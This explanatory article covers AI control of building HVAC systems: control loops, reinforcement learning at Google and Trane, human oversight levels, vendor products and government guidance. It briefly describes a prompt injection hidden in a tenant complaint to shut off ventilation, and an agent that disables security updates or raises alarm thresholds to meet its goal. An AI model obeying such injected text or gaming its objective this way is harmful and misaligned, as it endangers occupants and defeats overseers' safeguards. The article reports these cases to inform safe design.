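# Fully automated AI control of building climate systems: when it is acceptable and what safeguards it requires

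## How a building's climate is controlled and what full automation means

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps a building's temperature and humidity within a chosen range and brings in fresh air. In a large building, this equipment includes boilers, chillers, pumps, fans, dampers and valves. A computer system called the building management system (BMS) reads the sensors and controls the equipment. Space cooling alone accounts for around 10% of the world's electricity demand, according to a 2018 International Energy Agency figure cited in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes an AI experiment that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran on two commercial cooling plants.

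Most of this equipment runs on fixed rules that engineers wrote. In certain offices, campuses and data centres, AI systems now choose some of the settings, and in some of these buildings no person approves each change. People disagree about when that is acceptable. The answer depends largely on what the AI can change, which is usually less than the phrase "AI runs the building" suggests.

### From a sensor to a valve

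The fourth floor of a teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada makes a usable example. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) take it as their reference plant in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. One air-handling unit, a large box with fans, a filter and two coils, supplies six classrooms and an office area. It mixes air returning from the rooms with outdoor air, and the temperature of the mix is the flow-weighted average of the two:

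$$T_{mix} = x \, T_{outdoor} + (1 - x) \, T_{return}$$

where $x$ is the share of outdoor air. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, air comes back from the rooms at 21 °C, and the dampers admit half of each. The mix is then at 10.5 °C. Suppose also that the unit should deliver air at 12.8 °C (55 °F, a common year-round value). That target is a setpoint.

A sensor in the duct beyond the coils sends its reading of 10.5 °C to a small controller that runs only this machine, at the lowest tier of the BMS. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, gets a shortfall of 2.3 degrees, and signals the electronic valve on the heating coil to open slightly. More hot water from the boiler flows through the coil, the air warms, and the sensor sends a new reading. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. In most such loops, the valve position is a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated error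 and the error's rate of change (PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative). The upper tiers of the BMS log the reading, show it to the operators, and send the controller information it can't get from its sensors, such as the schedule and any new setpoint. Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) reports that a large building can have tens of thousands of BMS points, each of which is a single reading or command.

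The rooms have their own loops and setpoints. In one configuration that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the heating setpoint is 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and about 15.6 °C overnight. In a conventional building, a rule-based controller makes that switch, following fixed rules such as lowering the setpoint at 10 pm or starting a second chiller when the first can't keep up. Choosing setpoints and turning equipment on or off is called supervisory control. The local loops beneath it make the fast adjustments.

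Climate controls routinely act without waiting for a person. An ordinary household thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below the setpoint and off when the room reaches it. The householder only chooses the setpoint. So automatic action in itself can't be what divides people about AI in buildings.

### The chiller plant

Cooling gives the AI more to decide. In a large building, cold water circulates through coils and picks up heat from warm indoor air. The chiller plant then cools the water for reuse. Its chillers, which are in effect very large refrigerators, move the heat into a second water loop, and outdoor cooling towers remove it by evaporation. Big plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that the building still has cooling if one fails.

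Each chiller has a setpoint for the temperature of the water it produces. The chiller uses less energy to produce warmer water, but the pumps and fans have to move more water and air to deliver the same cooling, so the most efficient setpoint depends on the weather and on how many people and computers are inside. A building has many such settings, and Luo and colleagues point out that the number of combinations is enormous and that engineers find it hard and slow to write rules that come close to the best efficiency in all conditions. Even good rules become outdated as equipment ages and buildings change use.

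### What AI changes

An AI controller usually takes over the supervisory choices, such as the 12.8 °C setpoint, and leaves the local loops in place. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish systems that choose setpoints and schedules from those that tune a local PID loop, replace it or work in a hybrid with a planning model. The valve, coil and sensor stay the same in every case.

An engineer can read a rule-based controller's program and predict what the plant will do on a 35-degree afternoon. That isn't possible with a controller that learns from data, which may choose a combination of settings that nobody wrote down and perhaps nobody considered. These choices produce its savings, but they are also why people worry about it. Three types of controller make such choices, and go wrong, in different ways.

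Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building to plan ahead. It forecasts the next several hours, searches for the cheapest series of settings that keeps the rooms within bounds, applies only the first step, and then plans again with fresh readings. The forecasts can come from physics equations or from a neural network, as in a research system that Trane Technologies has announced. MPC is the easiest of the three methods to check, since engineers can inspect the plan and the model behind it. But the plan is only as good as the model. If a tenant moves a room full of servers onto the third floor and nobody updates the model, the plan will not account for the heat they produce. Luo and colleagues give several reasons for choosing a different method, including the work of building, validating and maintaining a detailed physical model for each site.

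Their own method was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a controller learns from data or trial which actions earn the most reward. The reward was simply low energy use. Every five minutes the system took in 50 measurements and sampled about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within fixed bounds. A group of neural networks then predicted, for each combination, the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The system kept a combination only if

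$$\mu + \alpha \sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted value of the limited quantity, $\sigma$ the disagreement among the networks, $\alpha$ a safety weight and $u$ the limit. From what remained it mostly chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it leaned towards an uncertain one on purpose, to gather data. The team retrained the networks every day.

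That design limits both the system's actions and their results. A limit on an action, such as a minimum temperature for the chilled water it can request, holds whatever the networks predict. A limit on a result, such as a temperature some time later, holds only if the prediction is right, and Luo and colleagues write that they found this impossible to guarantee. The predictions are likely to be weakest in unusual conditions, because a month of operation yields about 10,000 training examples, few of them from heat waves or equipment faults. Anything the designers left out of both the reward and the limits, whether noise or pump wear, has no effect on which action the system chooses.

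A language-model agent uses a large language model to plan and software tools to act. Unlike the other two, it can take in a tenant's complaint, a maintenance manual or an instruction in plain English. It might look up a sensor reading, conclude that a room is too warm and write a new setpoint to the BMS. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) notes that language models can struggle where outcomes must be exact and predictable, and that they occasionally give confident but inaccurate answers. He considers established, non-generative models a good fit for cooling. There is still little evidence on language models in real buildings, and several of the control systems in the review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) have run only in simulation.

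### In, on and out of the loop

For example, on a mild afternoon the AI might calculate that the plant would use less electricity by chilling water to 8 °C instead of 6 °C.

With a human in the loop, the calculation appears on a screen as a recommendation, and the setpoint changes only after an operator looks at it and clicks to approve. If the operator is away, the water stays at 6 °C.

With a human on the loop, the system changes the setpoint to 8 °C without waiting for approval. The operator supervises the plant, sees the change and can reverse it.

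With a human out of the loop, the AI changes the setpoint without anyone monitoring that decision. People may still review the energy bill and comfort complaints at the end of the month.

In all three cases a person may have decided beforehand that the chilled water must stay between, say, 5 and 10 °C. Such bounds are called operating limits, and they apply whether or not anyone is watching. People can also still intervene when they no longer make the individual decisions. For example, BrainBox AI, whose software powers a Trane product called Autonomous Control, has a system that acts without approval but keeps most of what people want when they ask for human control. According to Calado Varela, in *Lifting the veil on BrainBox AI’s data architecture*, an interview that the company published with its control and safety manager, the AI sends its commands at priority 9 on a standard scale where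 1 is the highest, and an operator's commands go in at priority 8. A technician can therefore turn a fan off for maintenance immediately (an override), and it stays off until the technician clears the command. If a building drops to 10 °C overnight, the system raises an alert and returns the equipment to the building's original controls, which serve as the fallback. A monitoring team is on duty around the clock.

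"Fully automated" thus describes a system in which no person approves each change. It can still have a supervisor, operating limits and an override. The dispute is over whether someone must approve changes first, but control systems can run too fast for anyone to review every cycle. BrainBox AI runs one every minute for water-side equipment and every five minutes for air-side equipment, or 1,440 and 288 a day. If a building requires approval, its operators must either accept fewer, slower changes or approve a day's plan at a time, and they lose some of the savings. Smolaks writes that advisory systems can't match the efficiency gains of fully automated ones, though they can help operators build confidence.

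### Where products stand in late 2026

The following account relies mostly on vendors' statements about their own products. Vendors have reasons to call a product autonomous when selling it and supervised when reassuring people about it, and Honeywell Technologies has done something close to both.

Honeywell launched its Forge Cognition platform in October 2026, putting AI agents and a simulated copy of the building on top of existing systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, an operator override at any time, and pilots at sites including a Dubai hotel, a Singapore mall and Nvidia's headquarters campus in California. At launch, Honeywell promised agents that can "autonomously coordinate actions", but for now the platform only advises operators. The company's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu,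 told Fortune "We have not opened up an autonomy right now" and expected people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*. The companies have identified an energy saving of close to 10% in the Nvidia pilot but have not yet achieved it. EBI One, a Honeywell control platform that followed in November, also uses Forge Cognition for advice, to "inform operator actions", according to Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026).

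Willow, a building-software company, makes Control Agents that adjust equipment within limits each customer sets. According to the company's description in Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026), the agents' settings range from recommending changes that await approval to acting on their own, with an override, a way to roll changes back and an audit trail. This is the clearest case of a product that can run under supervision. Willow says its new agent features are live in 47 countries, but it doesn't say how many customers let the agents act alone. Trane's new AI for chiller plants is harder to classify. The company says in Trane Technologies' *Trane® Introduces New AI and Digital Solutions* that the function "helps adjust" setpoints, which could describe a system that waits for approval or one that acts under supervision.

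Products that control building climate without human intervention are already on sale, and some are several years old. Trane Technologies (2023) introduced Autonomous Control in September 2023 as a service that identifies and carries out changes automatically around the clock. In its data sheet, Siemens (2026) describes *Comfort AI* as a cloud service that calculates the best temperature for each room every 15 minutes and commands it "without human interaction". Customers can switch it off at once for a room, a floor or the whole building. Siemens states in the contract terms that the service is not designed for high-risk systems that depend on it to work, and commits only to reasonable efforts towards 98% availability over a year. The remaining 2% is about a week, not counting the planned downtime and internet failures that the terms exclude, so buyers need another way to run the heating.

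Vigilent has applied machine learning to data centre cooling since 2008. Smolaks reports the company's claim that its product has never caused an outage, which the company credits to safeguards that switch to full cooling when the AI has a problem. Smolaks also names Phaidra and Etalytics among the products that set cooling parameters automatically. Google used AI to control cooling in its own data centres before the two commercial trials with Trane.

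Data-centre suppliers seem to be ahead of their customers in adopting AI. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of suppliers reported AI features in their products, with cooling among the leading uses, and another 25% had some in development. Only 31% of operators who answered Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) would let a properly trained AI control settings such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, while 71% would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Only 16% would accept automatic changes to how mechanical and electrical equipment is configured. Managers of ordinary offices may well be more relaxed, since a cooling failure in a data centre can mean an outage. The question also did not specify the type of AI, and Uptime Institute suspects that many respondents were judging by what they had read about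 consumer chatbots.

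## The case for letting AI act alone within fixed limits

People who would let AI run a building's climate without approval can accept that it will sometimes choose badly. They argue that having a person approve each decision takes more time and energy than it saves when tested limits bound every action and a bad setpoint causes only minor, slow harm that a better setpoint can fully undo.

A rough calculation shows how lopsided this can be. Let $c$ be the cost of one approval, $p$ the probability that a decision is harmful, $f$ the share of harmful decisions that the approver catches, and $h$ the damage a harmful decision does if it goes through. Approval is worth its cost only if

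$$p f h > c$$

Take a controller that decides every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each decision works 2.4 hours a day, in short pieces spread over the day and night. At an assumed 40 dollars an hour, each approval costs about 33 cents. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful and the operator catches half of those, approval pays only when a harmful decision does more than about 670 dollars of damage. An office that is slightly too cool until the next cycle doesn't come near that. (These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the savings lost while the AI waits for an answer.)

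The weak point is $h$, because the office example assumes that the harm ends when the controller decides again. A controller with a faulty sensor may repeat the same mistake every five minutes for a whole weekend, and $h$ must then include all the damage from that weekend. Supporters can reply that an operator who has approved hundreds of sensible requests is unlikely to spot the bad one, and that automatic limits, alarms and a fallback protect better against such mistakes, but this depends on how well those safeguards are engineered.

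### From advice to direct control at Google

Between 2016 and 2018, Google went from requiring human approval to letting AI control its data-centre cooling directly, for practical reasons. The details come from the company's own account and are now years old.

In 2016 the AI only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe a group of neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. The networks learned to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, overhead such as cooling and electrical losses adds half a unit of energy for every unit used for computing. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the team could check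 whether a recommendation would break an operating constraint.

In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the overhead by 15%. The second figure is smaller because cooling is only part of the overhead. Evans and Gao call the 40% reduction consistent, but they also write "up to 40 percent". Their published chart covers a single typical day, on which the team switched the recommendations on and then off.

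Operators still had to vet and carry out each recommendation. They learned from the system, for instance that spreading the cooling load over more machines can be better than using fewer. But they told the developers that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) presents direct control as the answer to that request.

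The new system worked in a five-minute cycle. A cloud-based AI took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. It picked the combination that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again and then carried it out. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

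1. The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and discards those with low confidence.
2. Each chosen action has to pass two checks, one against a list of constraints that the operators defined and one against the local control system's own constraints.
3. The cloud AI and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
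5. If the AI does violate a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
6. The switch is gradual, to prevent sudden changes in the plant.
7. Conventional rules are ready as a backup whenever the plant leaves AI control.
8. Operators can override the AI at any time, and their commands take precedence.

None of these eight mechanisms requires a person to approve an action. People chose the constraints beforehand and could take over afterwards, which makes this a system with a human on the loop. The mechanisms also back one another up to some extent. If the AI is confident but wrong, the local check may still stop the action, and if it doesn't, the monitoring may catch the effects. The later mechanisms are meant to keep violations short, since some will happen anyway. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often any of the mechanisms was used, so their account is better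 evidence of how Google designed the system than of how well the safeguards worked.

Gamble and Gao write that Google also deliberately kept the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even so, the plants' energy efficiency, measured in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, was 12% better at launch than before AI control, and around 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the further improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million in about the same period.

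A comparison with past performance can't fully separate the AI's contribution from the effects of milder weather or better equipment. The drop from 40% to 30% also doesn't measure how much the narrower range reduced savings, because the 2016 figure of 40% is for total cooling energy in one live test, while the 2018 figure of 30% is for efficiency averaged over a longer period.

Direct control may also have helped by stopping operators from rejecting good ideas because they looked strange. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator, told Gamble and Gao he was amazed to see the AI use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. During a tornado watch at a site in the Midwest, the AI changed the plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data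 Center Management System* (2018), a summary of another trade publication's story. On closer inspection, the settings proved right for saving energy in those conditions. An operator who had to approve them might well have refused. But during a tornado watch, an operator may reasonably care more about spare cooling capacity than about saving energy, and the summary covers only energy savings.

Google has published fairly little about the system since. The two commercial trials with Trane used a similar core algorithm, and Luo and colleagues report savings of about 9% and 13%. They note that commercial buildings are harder in one respect, because their cooling demand can change often with occupancy, while demand in a Google data centre is relatively stable. They classify both the trial algorithm and the data-centre one as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*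 (2026) applies a stricter standard and doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed cases unless a public primary source rules out predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety, since the case for letting the system act alone rests on the limits and the fallback under either method.

Google's current data-centre page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, gives an average PUE of 1.09 across all its data centres in 2025, against an average of 1.54 in an industry survey. The page doesn't give a separate figure for AI cooling control, and efficient buildings and hardware could account for much of the difference. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but such figures may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites.

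Success at Google also doesn't guarantee success in an ordinary office. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a competition proposal with co-authors from Google, says that most buildings still run as inefficiently as they did decades ago, and that most controllers work well only in the building they were developed for. The competition tests controllers on simulated buildings that are new to them. The organisers plan live trials at four sites afterwards, but entrants will never directly control the physical equipment.

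### Singapore's test

Google decided for itself how much human involvement its plants needed. The voluntary *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives a general method for making that decision. It sorts uses of AI into four categories, according to whether the harm from a wrong decision would be low or high in severity and in probability. In the worked example, an online shop recommends food products to customers. PDPC concludes that no human intervention is needed, however common poor recommendations are, because they do little harm when the customer still decides whether to buy.

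Besides the severity and probability of harm, PDPC says an organisation can consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether it is feasible to involve a person at all (in high-speed financial trading, for example, it isn't). For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises ensuring that a person can take control with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or that the system can shut down safely where human control isn't possible.

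An office is similar to the food shop. Suppose the AI sets a meeting room to 19 °C instead of 21 °C. People put on jackets, someone complains, and the room is comfortable again later that morning. Even if this happened every week, the severity would be low, so asking a facilities manager to approve every setpoint would be hard to justify. However, PDPC's definition of "out of the loop" gives people no override, which is further than most building owners would want to go. An office has no reason to give up an override, since it takes little effort to provide and leaves the AI free to act the rest of the time.

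On a hospital ward, the same two degrees could matter to a frail patient who can't put on a jacket or leave, and a ventilation fault can spread infection. A mistake may be no more likely there than in the office, but it would be more serious, so it's doubtful that the AI should act alone. At the least, PDPC's advice on safety-critical systems would apply, so nurses or engineers would need to be able to take over and have the information to do it well.

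It makes sense to apply the test to each action instead of the whole building. A hospital has offices and corridors as well as wards, and an AI that may only set ward temperatures between 21 and 23 °C poses less risk than one that may also change the airflow. Tighter limits can therefore move an action into a lower-risk category. But a setpoint limit restricts only the AI's actions, so a ward can still fall below 21 °C if a valve sticks.

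The test applies only loosely to buildings. PDPC wrote it for decisions that an organisation makes about a person or another organisation, and a chilled-water setpoint isn't about anyone in particular. The framework also isn't meant for organisations that only install an update to off-the-shelf software that now includes AI, and some landlords will probably acquire AI this way. Each organisation also decides for itself what counts as "low" or "high", so an owner who wants the savings has a reason to choose "low".

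Singapore has since applied similar reasoning to AI agents built on generative models. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls continuous human oversight of all agent work "impractical at scale" and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the requester confirms the fix and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A building owner could sort actions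 the same way, letting the AI adjust room setpoints on its own but not allowing it to change smoke control.

### How fast a building cools

Reversibility depends on how much happens before anyone reverses the mistake. For heating, a simple model gives an idea. A building without heating loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -\frac{T - T_{out}}{\tau}$$

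where $T$ is the indoor temperature, $T_{out}$ the outdoor temperature and $\tau$ a time constant, which is larger for heavy, well-insulated buildings. If the indoor temperature starts at $T_0$ and it stays equally cold outside, the solution is

$$T(t) = T_{out} + (T_0 - T_{out})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Assume that it is 21 °C inside and 0 °C outside, that $\tau$ is 40 hours, and that the AI's mistake turns the heating off completely. After five minutes, or one control cycle, the building has cooled by

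$$21 \times \left(1 - e^{-(5/60)/40}\right) \approx 0.04 \text{ °C}$$

Nobody would notice that. To find out when the building reaches 16 °C, set $T(t) = 16$ and solve for $t$:

$$t = 40 \times \ln(21/16) \approx 10.9 \text{ hours}$$

So a total loss of heating takes about 11 hours to make the building properly cold, and a morning shift could discover a fault from the night before and still have time to fix it. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show:

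| Time constant | Outdoor temperature | Cooling in five minutes | Time to reach 16 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0 °C | 0.04 °C | 10.9 hours |
| 10 hours | 0 °C | 0.17 °C | 2.7 hours |
| 40 hours | −20 °C | 0.09 °C | 5.2 hours |
| 10 hours | −20 °C | 0.34 °C | 1.3 hours |

Even in the last row, one bad cycle has almost no effect, which strongly supports the view that a person needn't approve each one. Several bad hours can do more harm. With a time constant of 40 hours and an outside temperature of −20 °C, the modelled building reaches freezing point after about 29 hours. If the heating fails at 6 pm on a Friday and nobody is alerted, the pipes could start to freeze late on Saturday night, and if one bursts, the control system can't reverse the damage.

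The model treats the building as a single well-mixed space, but a corner room with large windows cools faster than the core. It leaves out sunlight and the heat from people and equipment, which would slow the cooling. It also assumes that the worst the AI can do is turn the heating off. An AI that fully opened the outdoor-air dampers on a freezing night with the fans running would cool the rooms much faster, and could freeze a coil in the air-handling unit long before the rooms got cold. The model does not cover overheating, stale air, humidity or wear from switching a chiller on and off too often.

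The argument from slow, reversible harm doesn't fit data centres either, because their computers keep producing heat after the cooling stops and the temperature can rise dangerously within minutes. That makes Google an odd example to support it. If Google's cooling was safe without approval, that was mostly because of the operating limits, the fallback and the staff on site. Temperatures change more slowly in an ordinary office, but there is often nobody on duty at night.

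### What the view depends on

The argument for acting alone is strong where all of the following conditions hold, and it weakens quickly when one of them fails.

- The severity of harm is low. The worst likely result of a wrong action is discomfort or a higher bill, for the most vulnerable people in the rooms as well as for the average occupant.
- Effects are slow compared with the time that people or automatic checks need to notice a fault and respond. A five-minute control cycle is no help if the alarm goes to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday.
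- The harm is reversible. A cold room is, and a burst pipe or a ruined batch of medicine isn't.
- Success is measurable. Energy use is easy to meter, but the owner also needs readings of temperature, humidity and air quality in the rooms where people are, or the AI can save energy by making them uncomfortable without anyone finding out.
- Limits bound every action, including combinations of actions that are harmless one at a time, and the AI can't change those limits itself.
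- A working fallback can run the building without the AI, and someone has tested it under realistic conditions, including a lost internet connection.

Some of these conditions depend on the building and its occupants, so they can stop being met even if the AI doesn't change. If a landlord rents an office floor to a dialysis clinic, the controller and its limits stay the same, but a cold room may now be a medical problem for the occupants. PDPC's worked example includes a regular review of severity and probability, and a change of tenant is a good reason to hold one early.

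## The case for keeping a person in the decision

Some people want to keep a person in the decision largely because conditions like these can fail without anyone noticing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out their view in detail. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

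Operational technology (OT) means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies use a US government definition that gives building management systems as an example, along with industrial controls, fire control systems and systems that lock and unlock doors. But their advice is voluntary and meant for owners of critical infrastructure. That may include the owner of a hospital or a large data centre, but not the landlord of a five-storey office block. Most of the AI uses CISA lists involve predicting equipment faults or advising operators, and none involves choosing setpoints for a cooling plant, so applying the advice to climate control takes some interpretation.

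### Six reasons for caution

The agencies describe the risks in general terms and give no cases from buildings. The building examples below are illustrations.

A model can become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, a problem called model drift. Suppose a controller was trained on two years of data from an office that was full five days a week, and the tenant then switches to three. On Mondays, the AI cools the building for 400 people when only 60 are there. This only wastes energy, but changes in the equipment can cause worse problems. If scale in the pipes cuts a chiller's capacity by a third, a controller whose model still uses the full capacity may start the second chiller too late on a hot day. Daily retraining, which Luo and colleagues used, helps with gradual changes but less with the first heat wave after a change. In *Concept Note*, a plan for guidance from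 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sheh and Stanley (2026) suggest monitoring for conditions outside the range in which tests have shown that a system works.

Poor sensor data is harder to spot, because the fault can look like a saving. Many ventilation systems use carbon dioxide to judge how much outdoor air a room needs. Once the concentration has settled, the flow of outdoor air is

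$$Q = \frac{G}{C - C_{out}}$$

where $G$ is the rate at which people breathe out carbon dioxide, $C$ the concentration in the room and $C_{out}$ the concentration outdoors. Suppose the AI may let the room reach 1,000 parts per million, the outdoor level is 420, and the sensor reads 200 too low. The AI holds the reading at 1,000, the true level is 1,200, and the room gets only 580/780, or about 74%, of the intended outdoor air. In hot or cold weather, the energy meter shows an improvement. A rule-based controller would make the same mistake with the same sensor, but it wouldn't also learn from the bad readings. Nor would it help to have someone approve the AI's choices from a screen that shows 1,000. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, which here would mean going to the room with a handheld meter.

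It may also be hard to work out why an AI did something, which slows repairs and complicates audits. If a lobby is at 27 °C because a rule closed a chilled-water valve, a technician can find the rule, but if a neural network chose a combination of 12 settings, the technician may have only a record of its inputs and outputs. CISA encourages owners to explore tools that explain AI decisions, but calls it "an open question" whether such tools are good enough for OT. Operators also find it harder to judge a request for approval when the AI's reasons are unclear.

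AI control also gives attackers new ways to attack a building's systems. An AI in a vendor's cloud needs a connection to the BMS, which an intruder may be able to use. Attackers can also tamper with the AI's data or model, or hide instructions in text that a language model reads (prompt injection). A tenant's complaint, for example, might contain an instruction to switch off the sixth-floor ventilation. Contractors' access was a weak point before AI. The 2013 theft of 40 million Target customers' card details began with a refrigeration contractor's stolen login, according to *Hackers Don't Need Your Passwords. They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026).

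CISA prefers designs in which the building pushes data out and the outside system has no lasting access to the OT network. That suits an AI that only gives advice, but cloud control also has to send commands back. A device in the building can fetch them, which avoids accepting connections from the internet, but the plant will still carry out whatever the cloud service sends within its limits. Many owners also don't know what they have connected. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices. The lists were due in September 2024. An industry coalition quoted in the article blames a "gray zone" between IT departments and facilities managers.

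Staff who rarely run the plant themselves can lose the skill. A technician who hasn't started the standby chiller by hand in three years may have to do it during a heat wave when the AI fails. Russo (2026), in *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*, reports that Noda's product aims to ease a shortage of building engineers, and a building that buys it for that reason will have few people to take over. In a SANS Institute survey cited by The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The survey covers operational technology in general, and AI need not be the cause. An office also seldom needs fully manual operation if its rule-based controller still works. CISA lists maintaining human training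 among the benefits of having a person in the loop, but staff who only approve the AI's actions get little practice at running the equipment by hand.

CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, "as problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Suppose an AI saves fan energy by lowering the air pressure in the main duct slightly every hour. Each room's damper opens wider to let in the same amount of air, so the rooms stay comfortable and nobody complains. Eventually the dampers furthest from the fan are fully open, and the next reduction leaves those rooms short of air. An alarm on damper position would have given hours of warning, but only if someone had thought to set one up.

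### What the agencies ask for

CISA asks owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". It gives two grounds, safety and latency, meaning that an AI may respond too slowly for some processes. Latency hardly matters for a cooling plant whose setpoints change every five minutes, so for buildings the request rests on safety. The agencies don't say how much active control is too much. "Limit" is also weaker than "prohibit", and several of their other requests make sense only if some AI systems act without approval:

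- Where an AI actively updates control logic, owners should add points at which a person steps in. Safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the plant can trigger them.
- Owners should set thresholds for going back to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough. They should also have failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual operation.
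- Logs should make it possible to trace the AI's decisions, and should record the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.
- Language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

In an office, the AI could adjust the supply air temperature between 12 and 16 °C on its own, so the operator would have nothing to approve on an ordinary day. The AI would keep its current settings and call an operator if the room sensors and the return duct sensor disagreed by more than 2 degrees, or before stopping the last running chiller. The rule-based controller would take over if nobody answered within 15 minutes, or if the rooms stayed more than 2 degrees from their setpoints for half an hour. The log would label every AI command so that an investigator could later tell it from a technician's.

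This is consistent with how the agencies describe their own advice. In its press release about the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions", and CISA similarly wants operators involved "especially for critical OT operations and actions". Neither defines "critical". The request about control logic is also unclear. An AI that raises the chilled-water setpoint from 6 to 8 °C leaves the program in the local controllers unchanged, so an owner could argue that the request doesn't apply. The guidance therefore leaves much of the decision about where a person is necessary to the owner, as Singapore's framework does.

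The judgement about language models is the firmest of the four, but it covers only safety decisions. The definition of safety that CISA quotes includes occupational illness and damage to equipment or property, as well as fire and injury. Setting a meeting room to 22 °C is probably not a safety decision, but a language-model agent that decides whether to bypass the frost protection on a heating coil is making one, because the coil could burst.

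In May 2026, six of the nine agencies went further for language-model agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. One reason is that an agent may meet its goal in a way nobody intended. In the guidance's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they would require restarts. A building agent told to reduce alarms might similarly raise the temperature that triggers them.

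Even this stricter advice allows some automatic action. ASD's ACSC recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, much as Dayos did in IMDA's case study, and giving agents more independence in stages. It also concedes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Unlike supporters of autonomy, the agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature.

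### Inspecting building AI like fire systems

Owners can ignore the advice described so far, but Mary Michaels proposes legal requirements in *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems the Same*, an opinion article in Commercial Observer. Michaels was then completing a master's degree in security and cyber crime at New York University and had worked at a construction management firm. Michaels argues that AI that controls smoke ventilation, door access and backup power is critical infrastructure, even in a private tower, and that the city should inspect it as it inspects fire systems.

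According to Michaels, New York has no rule that requires anyone to inspect AI control software in private buildings. The existing inspection system suits steel, pipes and wiring, which an inspector can check once and trust for years, but software can change after people move in. A vendor's optimization might reduce fan speeds, or a cloud update might alter alarm thresholds, and no city inspector would see the change.

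Michaels wants the city's Department of Buildings to review and permit AI that controls access, safety or core building functions. Before anyone moves in, independent reviewers would check the intended safety logic and test what happens when the cloud connection fails or a sensor gives false readings. They would also check that the networks for life-safety equipment, general building IT and tenants are separate. Every year or two, inspectors would retest the live system, review its version history and check a sample of its decisions for drift. Higher-risk actions would require human approval.

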